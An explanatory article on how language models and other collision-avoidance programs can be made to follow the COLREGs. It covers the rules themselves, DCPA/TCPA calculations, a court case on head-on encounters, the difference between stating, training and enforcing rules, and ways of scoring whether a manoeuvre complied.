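# Making language models obey the collision-avoidance rules at sea (COLREGs)

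## What do the collision rules require, and what would it mean for a language model to be bound by them?

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) are the traffic rules for ships. Governments adopted them in 1972, and they took effect on 15 July 1977. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, maintains the text. The rules determine which of two approaching ships has to get out of the way, how it should do so, and what the other ship must do in the meantime. Their drafters wrote them for human officers, who keep a look-out, watch the radar and use their judgement. Researchers have begun to let large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, recommend or choose avoidance manoeuvres. Such a program can produce fluent advice that breaks the rules, and a ship that follows it may turn into the path the other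 ship is about to take.

IMO's overview, *COLREG*, lists 41 rules and four annexes. Nearly half of the rules deal with lights, shapes and sound signals. Part B, Rules 4 to 19, covers the conduct of ships, and its last amendments came into force in November 2003. A seller's notice for the newest official edition, eData LLC's *COLREGs, 2026* (2026), lists no amendments after those of 1 January 2016, which only added a part on auditing governments. The copies of Part B in a language model's training text therefore very probably match the law in force.

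### Who must do what

Rule 1, in IMO's *COLREG 2026 Edition* (2026), binds all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing ships can navigate. Harbours and rivers may have special rules, which should stay as close to the international ones as possible. "Vessel" covers every kind of water craft, including seaplanes, and the rule contains no exemption for a ship without a crew. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* that the international safety code for autonomous ships, adopted in 2026, also requires those ships to comply with the COLREGs.

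Rule 2 holds the vessel, its owner, its master and its crew responsible for the consequences of neglecting the rules or any precaution that ordinary seamanship requires. Software is not on that list, so a language model is "bound" by the COLREGs only in the sense that engineers must make its output fit what the law requires of the ship and its people. Rule 2 also permits a departure from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger, so the model should not always follow them literally.

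Rules 5 to 8 apply in any visibility. Every vessel must keep a proper look-out by sight, hearing and all other available means (Rule 5), and must keep to a safe speed, one at which it can still take effective action and stop in time (Rule 6). A safe speed depends on visibility, traffic, the ship's stopping distance, wind, current and depth of water, among other things. Rule 7 requires the ship to find out whether there is a risk of collision. The classic test uses the other ship's compass bearing, the direction in which it appears. If the other ship is approaching and its bearing does not appreciably change, there is a risk of collision. There can be a risk even when the bearing changes, for instance near a very large vessel or a tow. Officers must not make assumptions based on scanty information, especially scanty radar information, and if in doubt they must treat the risk as real.

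Rule 8 covers how to avoid a collision. NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, the US government's parallel edition, gives the international text of this rule and the rest of Part B. Action to avoid a collision should be positive and taken in ample time. A change of course or speed should be large enough for the other ship's crew to notice by eye or on radar, and the officer should avoid a series of small alterations. With enough sea room, a change of course alone may work best. If necessary, the ship must slow down or stop. Its action must result in passing at a safe distance, and the officer must keep checking until the other ship is past and clear.

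Rules 11 to 18 apply only to vessels in sight of one another. They define types of encounter and the role of each ship in them. In most encounters one ship is the give-way vessel, which must keep out of the way, and the other is the stand-on vessel, which must at first keep its course and speed.

Rule 13, on overtaking, comes first. A ship is overtaking if it comes up on another from more than 22.5° abaft the beam (the direction straight out to the side). At night, its crew would see the other ship's sternlight but neither of its sidelights. The overtaking ship must give way until it is past and clear, even if the bearing between the two ships changes. An officer who is unsure whether their ship is overtaking must assume that it is.

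Two power-driven vessels are meeting head-on when they are on opposite or nearly opposite courses and there is a risk of collision (Rule 14). Neither is the stand-on vessel, so both must turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side. Here too, an officer who is unsure whether the meeting is head-on must assume that it is.

When two power-driven vessels are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way under Rule 15, and it should avoid crossing ahead "if the circumstances of the case admit". Rule 16 adds that the give-way vessel must, as far as it can, take "early and substantial" action to keep well clear.

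Rule 17 covers the stand-on vessel, whose duty changes as the ships close. At first it must hold its course and speed so that the other ship can predict its path. Once the give-way vessel is clearly failing to do what the rules require, the stand-on vessel may manoeuvre. If it does so in a crossing between power-driven ships, it should, circumstances permitting, not turn to port for a ship on its own port side, because a give-way vessel that reacts late will probably turn to starboard and the two would again be on course to collide. Once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel cannot prevent the collision alone, the stand-on vessel must take whatever action will best help to avoid it. The give-way vessel must keep out of the way throughout.

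When the U.S. Coast Guard (1973) presented the new text to American mariners, it put the older words "privileged" and "burdened" in brackets beside "stand-on" and "give-way". "Privileged" is a poor description of a stand-on vessel, which must at first keep its course and speed even if its officer would like to turn. An automatic adviser that turns away from every approaching ship as early as it can will look cautious but will repeatedly break this requirement of Rule 17.

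These roles also depend on each vessel's type and ability to manoeuvre. Under Rule 18, a power-driven vessel keeps out of the way of sailing vessels, vessels engaged in fishing, vessels whose work restricts their manoeuvring (such as dredgers), and vessels not under command, meaning those that some exceptional circumstance has left unable to manoeuvre as the rules require. Sailing and fishing vessels give way to those less able to manoeuvre than themselves. Most vessels should also avoid impeding a deep-draught ship that can hardly leave its channel. The overtaking rule takes precedence over this order, so a sailing boat that overtakes a tanker gives way to it.

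Most of that structure does not apply in fog. Rule 19 governs ships that are in or near restricted visibility and cannot see each other, and it designates no stand-on vessel. A ship that detects another by radar alone must judge whether a close encounter or a risk of collision is developing and, if so, act in ample time. So far as possible, it should avoid turning to port for a vessel forward of its beam, unless it is overtaking that vessel, and avoid turning towards a vessel abeam or behind the beam. A ship that hears a fog signal apparently ahead must normally slow to the minimum speed at which it can still steer. Two ships on the same radar tracks can therefore have different duties in clear weather and in fog, so a model that receives only positions and speeds does not have enough information to determine which duties apply.

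All the encounter rules deal with ships in pairs. Lercher and colleagues give the example of a ship that must hold its course for one vessel overtaking it and turn to starboard for another crossing its path. They observe that the COLREGs put avoiding the collision above strict compliance but don't specify which of the conflicting rules to break.

### One crossing in numbers

Navigators describe an encounter by the distance between the ships at their closest point of approach (DCPA) and the time until they reach it (TCPA), assuming neither changes course or speed. DCPA indicates how severe a potential collision situation is and TCPA how urgent, according to *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021). Trainees using the system in *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) must report both, as an officer of the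 deck would to a captain who is not on the bridge.

Call the ship whose manoeuvre is in question the own ship and the one it meets the target ship. Let **p** be the target's position minus the own ship's position, and **v** the target's velocity minus the own ship's velocity. After a time *t* the target lies at **p** + **v***t* as seen from the own ship. The squared distance between them is smallest where its derivative, 2**p**·**v** + 2*t*|**v**|², equals zero. Solving for *t* gives TCPA, and the distance at that moment is DCPA:

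$$\text{TCPA} = -\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^{2}} \qquad\qquad \text{DCPA} = \frac{|\mathbf{v}\times\mathbf{p}|}{|\mathbf{v}|}$$

**v** × **p** stands for the single number *v*ₓ*p*ᵧ − *v*ᵧ*p*ₓ. *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* (Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas in this form, with two provisos. If the ships have the same velocity, the distance between them never changes, so DCPA is the present distance and TCPA is zero by convention. If TCPA is negative, the closest approach is in the past, so a small DCPA alone does not prove danger. The paper also shows that two circular ships that do not yet overlap will collide if and only if TCPA is positive and DCPA is no larger than the sum of their radii.

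Suppose the own ship is steering north at 12 knots in clear weather. The target is 3 nautical miles east and 3 north of it, steering west at 12 knots. Both are ordinary power-driven ships. Measured as (east, north), the target's relative position **p** is (3, 3) and its relative velocity **v** is (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12). The cross product is −36 + 36 = 0, so DCPA is zero. TCPA is 72/288 of an hour, or 15 minutes. An officer on the own ship would see the target getting closer on a steady bearing of 045°, which is the warning sign in Rule 7. The target is on the starboard side, so the own ship must give way under Rule 15.

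Suppose the own ship turns 10° to starboard at once. Its velocity becomes (2.08, 11.82) and **v** becomes (−14.08, −11.82), with a length of 18.39. The cross product is now −6.80, and 6.80/18.39 gives a DCPA of 0.37 nautical miles. The other rows below use the same calculation, which assumes that the target holds its course and that the own ship's change takes effect instantly. A real ship needs time to turn and much longer to slow down, so the figures are idealised.

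| Own ship's action | DCPA (nautical miles) | TCPA (minutes) | Own ship passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.0 | Collision |
| 10° to starboard | 0.37 | 13.8 | Astern of the target |
| 30° to starboard | 1.10 | 11.8 | Astern of the target |
| 60° to starboard | 2.12 | 9.5 | Astern of the target |
| Slow to 6 knots | 1.34 | 18.0 | Astern of the target |
| 30° to port | 1.10 | 20.5 | Ahead of the target |

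The timing of a turn matters as much as its size, which is why the rules call for "early and substantial" action. A 10° turn avoids the collision by less than 700 metres, and the officer on the other bridge might not even notice it. A 60° turn is easy to notice and makes the ships pass more than two miles apart. After ten minutes without action, the ships are 1.41 miles apart, a third of the original distance, on the same bearing. Any turn made then gives a third of the DCPA it would have given at the start, so the 60° turn gives only 0.71 miles.

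The 30° turn to port in the last row gives the same DCPA as a 30° turn to starboard, so a program that compared only DCPA would rate them equal. But the port turn takes the own ship across the target's bow, about 1.3 miles ahead of it. Rule 15 requires a give-way vessel to avoid crossing ahead where circumstances allow. Here there is open water to starboard, so the port turn breaks the rule even though it avoids a collision.

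This matters because the 1.1-mile DCPA depends on the target keeping its course and speed. If the target's officer sees a give-way vessel turning the wrong way and responds by turning 30° to starboard, as Rule 17 may well permit, the relative velocity again points straight at the own ship. DCPA falls back to zero, with a collision due in 41 minutes. If both ships had turned 30° to starboard, their turns would have combined to give a DCPA of 2.1 miles. The rules coordinate two officers who may never speak to each other, and a manoeuvre that is safe only if the target does not react can undo that coordination.

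Dietrich and colleagues define a signed DCPA, which omits the absolute value and so distinguishes the two turns. In this encounter, it is −1.10 for the starboard turn and +1.10 for the port turn. They also warn that when measurements are imprecise, a program that calculates separate ranges for DCPA and TCPA discards the information about which values can occur together, so the two ranges no longer determine whether a given velocity leads to a collision.

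### What a language model does with an encounter

A language model is a neural network, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, that its developers have trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. It produces whole answers by repeatedly predicting the next word, starting from a text called the prompt. A general-purpose model has no extra training for navigation.

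The model cannot observe an encounter directly, so other software must first describe it in words. *Navigation-GPT* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a navigation assistant built from two language models, gives an example. The own ship heads 269.6° at 4.2 knots, and another ship, almost dead ahead at 2,725.6 metres, heads 87.6° at 5.2 knots. The description puts their closest approach 11.1 minutes away, at a distance of 0.1 nautical miles. The desired answer classes the meeting as head-on, has both ships turn right, and puts the own ship on a heading of 294°. This advice agrees with Rule 14, but the stated time does not match the other figures. At those speeds and that distance, the formula above gives a TCPA of about 9.4 minutes. A language model continues the text it is given and will not necessarily flag such a mismatch.

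Besides the positions of the ships, a prompt can include instructions, the wording of the rules, worked examples and the format of the answer. Changing any of these leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Are LLMs Ready for COLREGs?* compares minimal, moderate and detailed prompts for ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude in the same five multi-ship scenarios.

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour by training it further on examples of the task, such as encounters paired with the manoeuvres that experienced captains approve. Ma and colleagues use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a version that needs less computing power. It freezes an existing weight matrix *W*₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the model computes with *W*₀ + *BA* and training adjusts only *B* and *A*. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, this leaves 64,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million.

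In a tool call, the model outputs the name of an ordinary program and the inputs it needs, in an agreed format. Surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the prompt as text. One of the tools in Navigation-GPT calculates DCPA and TCPA, but the model still has to decide what to do about the results.

### "Rule embedding" and three ways to bind a model

In February 2025, Ma and colleagues described a lack of systematic research on making language models' decisions adhere to navigation regulations, "a challenge often referred to as the 'rule embedding' problem". They cite no source for this usage, and nobody seems to have used the phrase in print before them for ships or for language models, so it is better to treat it as their own label than as an established term.

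The term "rule embedding" is older and has had other meanings. *ReNN* (Wang, 2018) lists it as a keyword for a neural network that detects local patterns in data, applies rules from domain knowledge to those patterns, and combines the two in a final inference. In *RulE* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), a rule embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that represents a logical rule in the same learned space as the facts it connects. This second meaning has since reached the maritime literature. The system in *WaterVideoQA* (2026) cuts maritime regulations into passages, turns each into a vector, and retrieves those whose vectors lie closest to a description of the scene. Rule embedding here is a way to find the right passage, whereas Ma and colleagues were concerned with whether the model then obeys it.

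The phrase also covers different ways of applying a rule to a language model. Developers can state the rule to the model, train the model to follow it, or enforce it.

A *stated* rule is text in the prompt. For the crossing above, the prompt could include the whole of Rule 15. Anyone can then read what the model received, and an amendment to the rules requires only an edit to the text. But the model can still quote Rule 15 correctly and then recommend a 30° turn to port. *WaterVideoQA* calls its retrieved passages "hard logical boundaries", which is too strong, because they constrain the model only to the extent that it follows them.

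A rule is *trained in* when examples or rewards have shifted the weights so that compliant answers become more likely. After training on enough crossings in which captains turned to starboard, the model should rarely choose a port turn, even if the prompt never mentions Rule 15. How rarely has to be measured, and the weights contain no line that an inspector could read and compare with the regulation. The model also learns whatever else is in the examples, including mistakes.

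An *enforced* rule is part of a runtime checker, a program outside the model that tests each proposed manoeuvre against a formal version of the rules and can block it. For this one crossing, a crude checker could reject any turn with a positive signed DCPA. Even if the model kept proposing the port turn, the ship would never carry it out.

Training an agent to follow the rules can be much less reliable than enforcing them. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) tested agents that are not language models and that learn to steer a simulated ship by trial, error and reward. Agents that learned the rules only through rewards still broke them frequently after training, while the agent that could choose only verified actions always complied. The guarantee covers the rules as the paper formalises them, for two power-driven vessels on the open sea.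 It applies to a real ship only as far as that formal version captures the COLREGs and the sensor data are right.

Navigation-GPT relies on stating the rules and on training. Its prompts set out the task and its constraints, its smaller model is fine-tuned on captains' decisions, and its larger model reviews the smaller one's advice and sometimes overrides it. That review may well catch errors, but it is not enforcement in the sense used here, because the reviewer is also a language model and gets the rules only from its prompt and training.

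## Why can the rules not be copied straight into a program?

A runtime checker can enforce a rule only after someone has turned it into a test with a definite answer. This is easy for a few of the COLREGs, such as the overtaking rule, which gives an angle that a program can compare with a measured one. Most of the others rely on words that a trained officer interprets in each situation, and a programmer has to replace those words with numbers that the treaty does not supply.

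### Words without numbers

Rule 8 calls for action "in ample time" and for "good seamanship", and Rule 16 for "early and substantial" action. Neither rule gives a figure in minutes, degrees or miles. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, Porathe asks whether words such as "early" and "substantial" need numbers before ships can sail themselves.

Records of real traffic offer a rough guide. *COLREG 2* (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023), the report of a Swedish simulation project, cites an analysis of 13 days of AIS data (the position and course reports that ships broadcast by radio) from Norwegian waters. On average, ships took action 18 to 20 minutes before the closest approach and passed about 0.6 nautical miles apart. But individual cases varied widely, and AIS data don't include visibility, waves or what the officers said to each other by radio. Some of the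 recorded manoeuvres may also have broken the rules, so a program that copied the averages could be partly imitating violations.

A programmer still has to pick a number, and the choice can change which manoeuvre the program suggests. Weber and colleagues worked mainly with AIM, a program by the company Wärtsilä that suggests manoeuvres to officers. It responds to a target once the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) falls below a limit set by the user. They gave it the same three-ship encounter with limits of 18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes. A later start requires a bigger turn, but AIM also suggested different types of manoeuvre at different limits. An officer on another ship has no way of knowing which limit is in use.

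SHIPMAN, a simulator by the company SEAMADE, uses distance instead. In the project's runs, it began to avoid a crossing ship at 30 ship lengths and an oncoming one at 40. For a ship 169 metres long, 30 lengths is 2.7 nautical miles. Officers vary their distances, acting earlier in heavy seas and accepting closer passes in dense traffic.

### The same bearing, opposite duties

Even the 22.5° that defines overtaking is not straightforward to code, because the angle is measured from the beam of the ship ahead. To test it, a program must work out the direction of its own ship as seen from the ship ahead, which requires that ship's heading as well as its bearing from the own ship.

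A 10° difference in another ship's heading can reverse which ship must give way. Suppose the own ship is steering north at 12 knots, and a slower power-driven ship, the target, lies 3 nautical miles west and 3 north of it. If the target is heading 030° at 8.8 knots, the two are on a collision course, and the own ship is 15° abaft the target's starboard beam. This is a crossing, so the target must give way and the own ship must at first hold its course. If the target is instead heading 020° at 9.4 knots, the ships are still on a collision course, and the own ship's officer still sees the target on a steady bearing of 315°. But the own ship is now 25° abaft the target's beam, so it is overtaking and must give way.

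Radar tracks a ship's course over the ground, which is the direction in which it moves. In a cross-current, this differs from its heading, the direction in which it points. Weber and colleagues tell developers to use heading and speed through the water, and warn that motion over the ground can make a head-on meeting look like a crossing. But in a 2021 collision case about the crossing rule, the UK Supreme Court treated course over the ground as the direction that mattered. A programmer therefore cannot tell from the rules alone which direction the program should use.

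### How nearly is "nearly reciprocal"?

Rule 14 covers ships on "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses", meaning opposite or almost opposite ones, but sets no limit for "nearly". A collision off southern Greece shows why that can matter. The bulk carriers *Kiveli* and *Afina I* were approaching each other before dawn on 13 March 2021, in good visibility. In the trial judgment, *Monford Management Limited (The Owners of the KIVELI) v Afina Navigation Limited*, Bryan (2025) reconstructs the encounter from the ships' recorders.

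Twenty-two minutes before the impact, the ships were 8.7 nautical miles apart and their headings were 7° from exactly opposite. If neither had turned, they would have passed starboard side to starboard side, about 400 metres apart. *Kiveli*'s chief officer, alone on the bridge, made two small turns to port. He later told the court that he had been prepared to pass *Afina I* starboard to starboard at 200 metres. *Afina I*'s chief officer expected *Kiveli* to turn to starboard for a port-to-port passing, and eventually began such a turn himself. *Kiveli* then turned hard to port, and its bow hit *Afina I*'s side.

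The owners of the two ships disagreed about the type of encounter even with minute-by-minute data in front of them. *Kiveli*'s owners argued that it was a crossing, which would have made *Afina I* the give-way vessel. The judge, Bryan, held that it was head-on, so both ships should have turned to starboard, and put 80% of the blame on *Kiveli*. Its officer had not kept a proper look-out, so the difficulty of the rule was not the only cause of the collision.

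On appeal they argued that a ship is "nearly ahead" only within 3° of the bow on either side, because sidelights must fade out between 1° and 3° beyond the bow line. Lord Justice Foxton (2026), in *KIVELI & AFINA I*, rejected this limit because the rule "is simply not expressed in such precise terms". He cites a textbook that derives a rule of thumb of 5 to 6° from earlier cases, for both the bearing and the difference in courses. The book also notes that some American courts have allowed 11.25°, and that the crews of tugs and fishing vessels may not be able to measure bearings so precisely.

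A programmer in search of a number might well settle on 6°. In this encounter, that figure gives contradictory results:

| Time before collision | Headings differ from opposite by | *Kiveli*'s bearing off *Afina I*'s bow | 6° test on headings | 6° test on bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 minutes | 7.0° | 4.9° | Crossing | Head-on |
| 12 minutes | 5.3° | 6.4° | Head-on | Crossing |

Within ten minutes, the results of both tests change, in opposite directions. Foxton held that once Rule 14 applies, it continues to apply until the risk of collision has passed. A program must therefore store its first classification of an encounter. Recalculating it every few seconds would be legally wrong and give erratic results.

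Rule 14 requires a ship in doubt to assume that the meeting is head-on. A bare threshold also leaves no room for that doubt, because 5.9° falls on one side and 6.1° on the other. The programmer would have to add a band of uncertainty and choose its width. It helps that some actions are right whether the ships are meeting head-on or crossing. Bryan found that *Afina I*'s turn to starboard was right in both cases and that *Kiveli*'s turn to port was wrong in both.

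### Duties that clash, change or give way

A ship's duties towards other ships can conflict, so a program can classify each pair of ships correctly and still have no manoeuvre that obeys all the rules. *COLREG 2* describes a scenario off Halland, Sweden, in which ship A is overtaking ship B and meeting ship C head-on. B must keep its course and speed for A but give way to C, and all three ships have little room to the east.

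Rule 17 changes what the stand-on vessel may or must do as an encounter develops, but it doesn't give exact times. A program needs one test for when the give-way vessel's failure becomes "apparent", so that the stand-on vessel may act, and another for when it must act. Weber and colleagues note that a stand-on vessel that acts too soon will probably share the blame for any collision. AIM often acted too soon. It surrounds the ship with a safety domain, an area that others should not enter, and it used the same domain whether the ship had to give way or stand on. In the overtaking simulations with two ships, the one ahead never kept its course and speed as Rule 17 requires. Weber and colleagues also point out that a stand-on vessel could break the rule by following its planned route, if the plan includes a change of speed at the wrong moment.

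Rule 2 can justify departing from the other rules. In another simulation, a ship heading north-east, with shallow water to starboard, met one heading south-west. Rule 14 required both to turn to starboard. AIM turned the north-east-bound ship to port under some settings, which broke Rule 14, and to starboard under others, shrinking the safety domain to fit. When the researchers added a stationary fishing boat, the ship passed 260 metres from the shallows, although charts can misplace a shoal by more than 500 metres.

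Weber and colleagues doubt that Rule 2 would excuse the port turn, because the rule permits departures only to avoid immediate danger and there may have been none yet. They suggest that the south-west-bound ship should see the other's difficulty and make an early, bold turn to starboard so the other can keep its course. The officers might also talk by radio. To reproduce this, a program would have to recognise when another ship lacks room and do more than its share to avoid a collision. Weber and colleagues cite a survey of avoidance methods that found no papers covering situations where Rule 2 might apply.

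### What happens when different algorithms meet

*COLREG 2* mainly examined how such differences affect traffic. The study used three coastal scenarios, each with three ships, that human navigators had handled in an earlier simulator project, and let software control all the ships. The runs with AIM alone varied the time limit (12 or 18 minutes) and the safety domain, which extended either 0.3–0.4 nautical miles or 1 nautical mile ahead. For the Halland scenario, the study also tested six combinations of AIM and SHIPMAN, first with AIM's default domain and then with the larger one. The weather was calm, visibility was good and the sensors were practically perfect.

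All the head-on encounters between two ships in open water ended in a safe passing that complied with the rules. A crossing between a container ship and a tanker with mismatched settings went less smoothly. The container ship, which was the give-way vessel and had a small safety domain, at first did not classify the tanker as a danger, then switched back and forth, and finally turned to starboard. This brought its predicted path into the tanker's larger domain, so the tanker also turned to starboard when it should have stood on. That opened a gap, and the container ship turned back to port. Each program followed its own settings, but an officer on either ship would not have understood the other ship's movements.

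With three ships, some combinations of settings produced orderly tracks similar to the human ones, while others produced erratic tracks. The human tracks were all orderly, even though navigators differ in experience and in how much risk they accept. Weber and colleagues conclude that professional mariners share an understanding of how to apply the rules, and that autonomous ships need common standards that reflect it.

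The simulations show that mismatched numbers can make ships unpredictable to one another, but not how often this would happen at sea. The researchers compared the tracks by eye and did not score them for safety or compliance. AIM was still under development, and Wärtsilä did not intend it to steer without an officer's approval. In the earlier project, navigators could choose among its suggestions and adapt them as the other ships moved.

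### How earlier programs handled the rules

Researchers wrote collision-avoidance programs for decades before language models arrived, and each method puts the numbers missing from the rules in a different place. Many programs left the rules out. Weber and colleagues cite a 2021 review in which only 48% of studies complied with the COLREGs.

*Rule-based programs* use explicit numbers. SHIPMAN, for example, classifies the encounter and carries out a fixed response, such as steering for a point five ship lengths astern of a crossing ship. Other ships can easily recognise the resulting turn. *Towards LLM Enhanced Decision* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ship collision avoidance, says that such systems are limited by how complete their list of rules is.

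*Velocity obstacles* turn the problem into geometry. For each target, the program works out which of the own ship's possible velocities would lead to a collision if the target kept its course and speed. These form a cone, and the own ship must choose a velocity outside it. In the version by Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, the program solves

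$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert \mathbf{v}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{ref}}\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{n}_i\cdot(\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{v}_{0,i})\ge 0 \ \text{ for every target } i$$

Here **v** is the new velocity and **v**_ref is the velocity the ship would take with no other traffic. The point **v**₀,ᵢ lies on one edge of target *i*'s cone, and **n**ᵢ points outwards from that edge. (The full version also limits speed.) Each cone has two edges, one for a manoeuvre to starboard and one for a manoeuvre to port, and the COLREGs determine which one is used. Another part of the program must interpret the rules and choose the edge before the formula can be applied. Preset limits on DCPA and TCPA determine which targets are included. If no velocity satisfies every condition, the program tells the ship to stop, which may be safe, but Rule 17 first requires a stand-on vessel to keep its course and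 speed.

*Model predictive control* simulates the ship's motion ahead in time, searches for the best series of rudder and engine commands, carries out the first and then repeats the search. Programmers can include the rules as hard limits or as penalties for undesirable manoeuvres. The method can allow for a ship's slow response to its rudder, but Wu and colleagues note that it depends on an accurate model of how the hull behaves in water and performs poorly in sudden gusts. Patil and colleagues add that the computation can grow sharply with more traffic and when the simulation runs further ahead.

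In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to collect as many points as possible, so the designer has to express the rules as a score. One system that Wu and colleagues describe receives 10 points for a successful avoidance, plus a weighted sum of five further scores. It loses 10 points for coming within 0.3 nautical miles of the target and 1 for a predicted danger. The weights determine how much compliance matters relative to other goals, but the COLREGs don't specify the weights. The open-sea tests described earlier showed that agents trained this way can keep breaking the rules.

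Other researchers have written the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. This gives a checker exact conditions to test, but someone still has to choose the thresholds.

### Would a language model do better?

The argument for language models begins with the fact that the rules are text, and applying them takes judgement about circumstances that no programmer can list in advance. Wu and colleagues think reinforcement learning is reaching its limits on this problem, partly because designers reduce the rules to fixed rewards. They propose a layered system for future ships in which a language model turns radar, AIS and camera data into a written summary of the scene, including the areas that fog or glare makes uncertain.

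In the encounter beside the shallows, a good officer would notice that the other ship has no room to starboard and would make space for it. That is awkward to express as a limit on DCPA but easy to put in a sentence, which a language model can work with. Explanations of "good seamanship", such as those in textbooks and court judgments, are also written in prose, so a model can learn from them without anyone first converting them into numbers.

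A ship needs a definite heading, so a language model has to classify each encounter even when the rules are ambiguous. A model that calls a 7° encounter head-on has applied some cutoff between head-on and crossing, but nobody can look it up. The cutoff may change if the prompt describes the same scene in different words. SHIPMAN's figure of 30 ship lengths is crude, but an inspector can read it, another developer can adopt it and a court can criticise it. A language model's fluent explanation may even hide the ambiguity, because it gives the reader a plausible reason for one classification and no sign that the model could have given an equally plausible reason for the other.

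How a program interprets the rules also matters to everyone else on the water. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) notes that the opacity of neural networks makes a ship's actions hard to predict, both for nearby seafarers and for its own remote operators. Foxton stresses that mariners of every nationality, including amateurs, must be able to understand and apply the COLREGs, and that courts should interpret them uniformly. An interpretation that no other officer expects defeats that purpose, even if it is legally defensible. Weber and colleagues expect the problem to persist with more advanced machine learning, because two systems may weigh the same circumstances differently.

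This objection does not rule language models out. Human officers also rely on unwritten thresholds that nobody can inspect. Officers are predictable because their thresholds are similar, as the orderly human tracks in *COLREG 2* suggest. Developers would have to demonstrate the same agreement for language models, across different descriptions of one encounter and across models from different companies, before an officer on another ship could rely on the models' judgement.

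## How can one tell whether a manoeuvre complied with the rules?

Researchers usually test a collision-avoidance program by running it through simulated encounters and judging the tracks. Many then report that the program complies with the COLREGs without defining compliance. *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues, 2018) cites seven such papers. In one of them, the program rightly never turned to port in a head-on meeting, but it did not seem to favour turns large enough for the other ship to notice, as Rule 8 requires. Whether a tester would call it compliant depends on whether they measured the size of its turns as well as their direction.

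### From collision counts to the size of a turn

The simplest measure is the share of runs that end in a collision, but a program with no collisions may still break the rules in every run. The closest distance between the ships is more informative, because it reveals turns that are too small or too late. But in the earlier crossing example, the 30° turn to port would score higher on distance than both the 10° turn to starboard and the 60° turn made ten minutes late, although the port turn breaks Rule 15. Woerner and colleagues therefore combine distance with the angles at which the ships see each other at the closest point. A ship that crosses ahead of another can then score lower than one that passes astern at the same distance. They also replace the simple division between collision and success with four distances chosen by the evaluator: preferred, minimum acceptable, near miss and collision.

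Another test is whether the program identified the right encounter type. This requires an agreed answer, but testers use different limits to separate the types. Woerner and colleagues by default treat a meeting as head-on if each ship lies within 13° of the other's bow. *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance*, by Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, uses 5°. Twelve minutes before it hit *Afina I*, *Kiveli* lay 6.4° off the other ship's bow. A tester who classified the encounter at that moment would call it head-on with the 13° limit, as the courts did, and crossing with the 5° limit.

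A language model can also identify the encounter type correctly and still choose the wrong action, for example by citing Rule 15 but recommending a turn to port. The officer-training system in *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* asks separately which vessel poses the risk, how close it will come, which rule applies and what to do. Asking a model the same questions would show where its reasoning fails.

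The direction of the turn is easy to check, but a program can often get it right without distinguishing one kind of encounter from another. A program that always turned to starboard would usually pass when meeting head-on, giving way in a crossing or overtaking. It would fail only as the stand-on vessel, so a test set with few stand-on cases would make it look competent.

It is harder to judge whether a manoeuvre was early enough and large enough, because the rules give no figures. Woerner and colleagues report that case law puts the smallest noticeable turn at 35°, while common practice often requires at least 30°. A tester also has to decide how to treat several small turns that add up to a large one.

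### Scores for each rule

Woerner and colleagues turn these criteria into a score from 0 to 100% for each rule. A give-way vessel starts with full marks and loses some for acting late, turning too little or passing too close. For late action, the program multiplies the score *R* by a factor that depends on how far the other ship had approached:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R\left(1 - D\,\frac{r_{\text{detect}} - r_{\text{manoeuvre}}}{r_{\text{detect}}}\right)$$

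Here *r*_detect is the distance at which the ship detected the target, *r*_manoeuvre is the distance at which it acted, and *D* is the largest deduction the evaluator allows. Suppose *D* is 60% and the own ship in the earlier crossing detects the target at 4.24 miles. If it turns at once, it keeps 100%. If it waits ten minutes, until the ships are 1.41 miles apart, it loses (4.24 − 1.41)/4.24, or two-thirds, of the 60%. That is a deduction of 40%, so it keeps 60%.

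Under the formula, a ship that detects a target at 12 miles and turns at 4 loses two-thirds of *D*. A ship with poorer radar that first detects the target at 4 miles and turns immediately loses nothing, even though it turns at the same distance.

Default settings also affect the compliance score. The penalty for a small turn falls steadily from 50% for no turn to zero at 30°, but by default the program ignores any penalty below 30%. A turn of more than 12° therefore incurs no penalty for being too small, although Woerner and colleagues treat 30° as the accepted standard. An evaluator can change this setting, so a compliance score means little unless the reader knows which settings were used.

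The criteria for scoring the stand-on vessel need to change during the encounter. At first, the vessel loses marks for turning more than 2°, with the penalty rising to 50 percentage points at 30°. Once a collision threatens and the other ship has not acted, the score should depend mainly on whether the stand-on vessel gets clear. Woerner and colleagues note that courts have repeatedly put part of the blame, usually 25%, on stand-on vessels that failed to manoeuvre before a collision.

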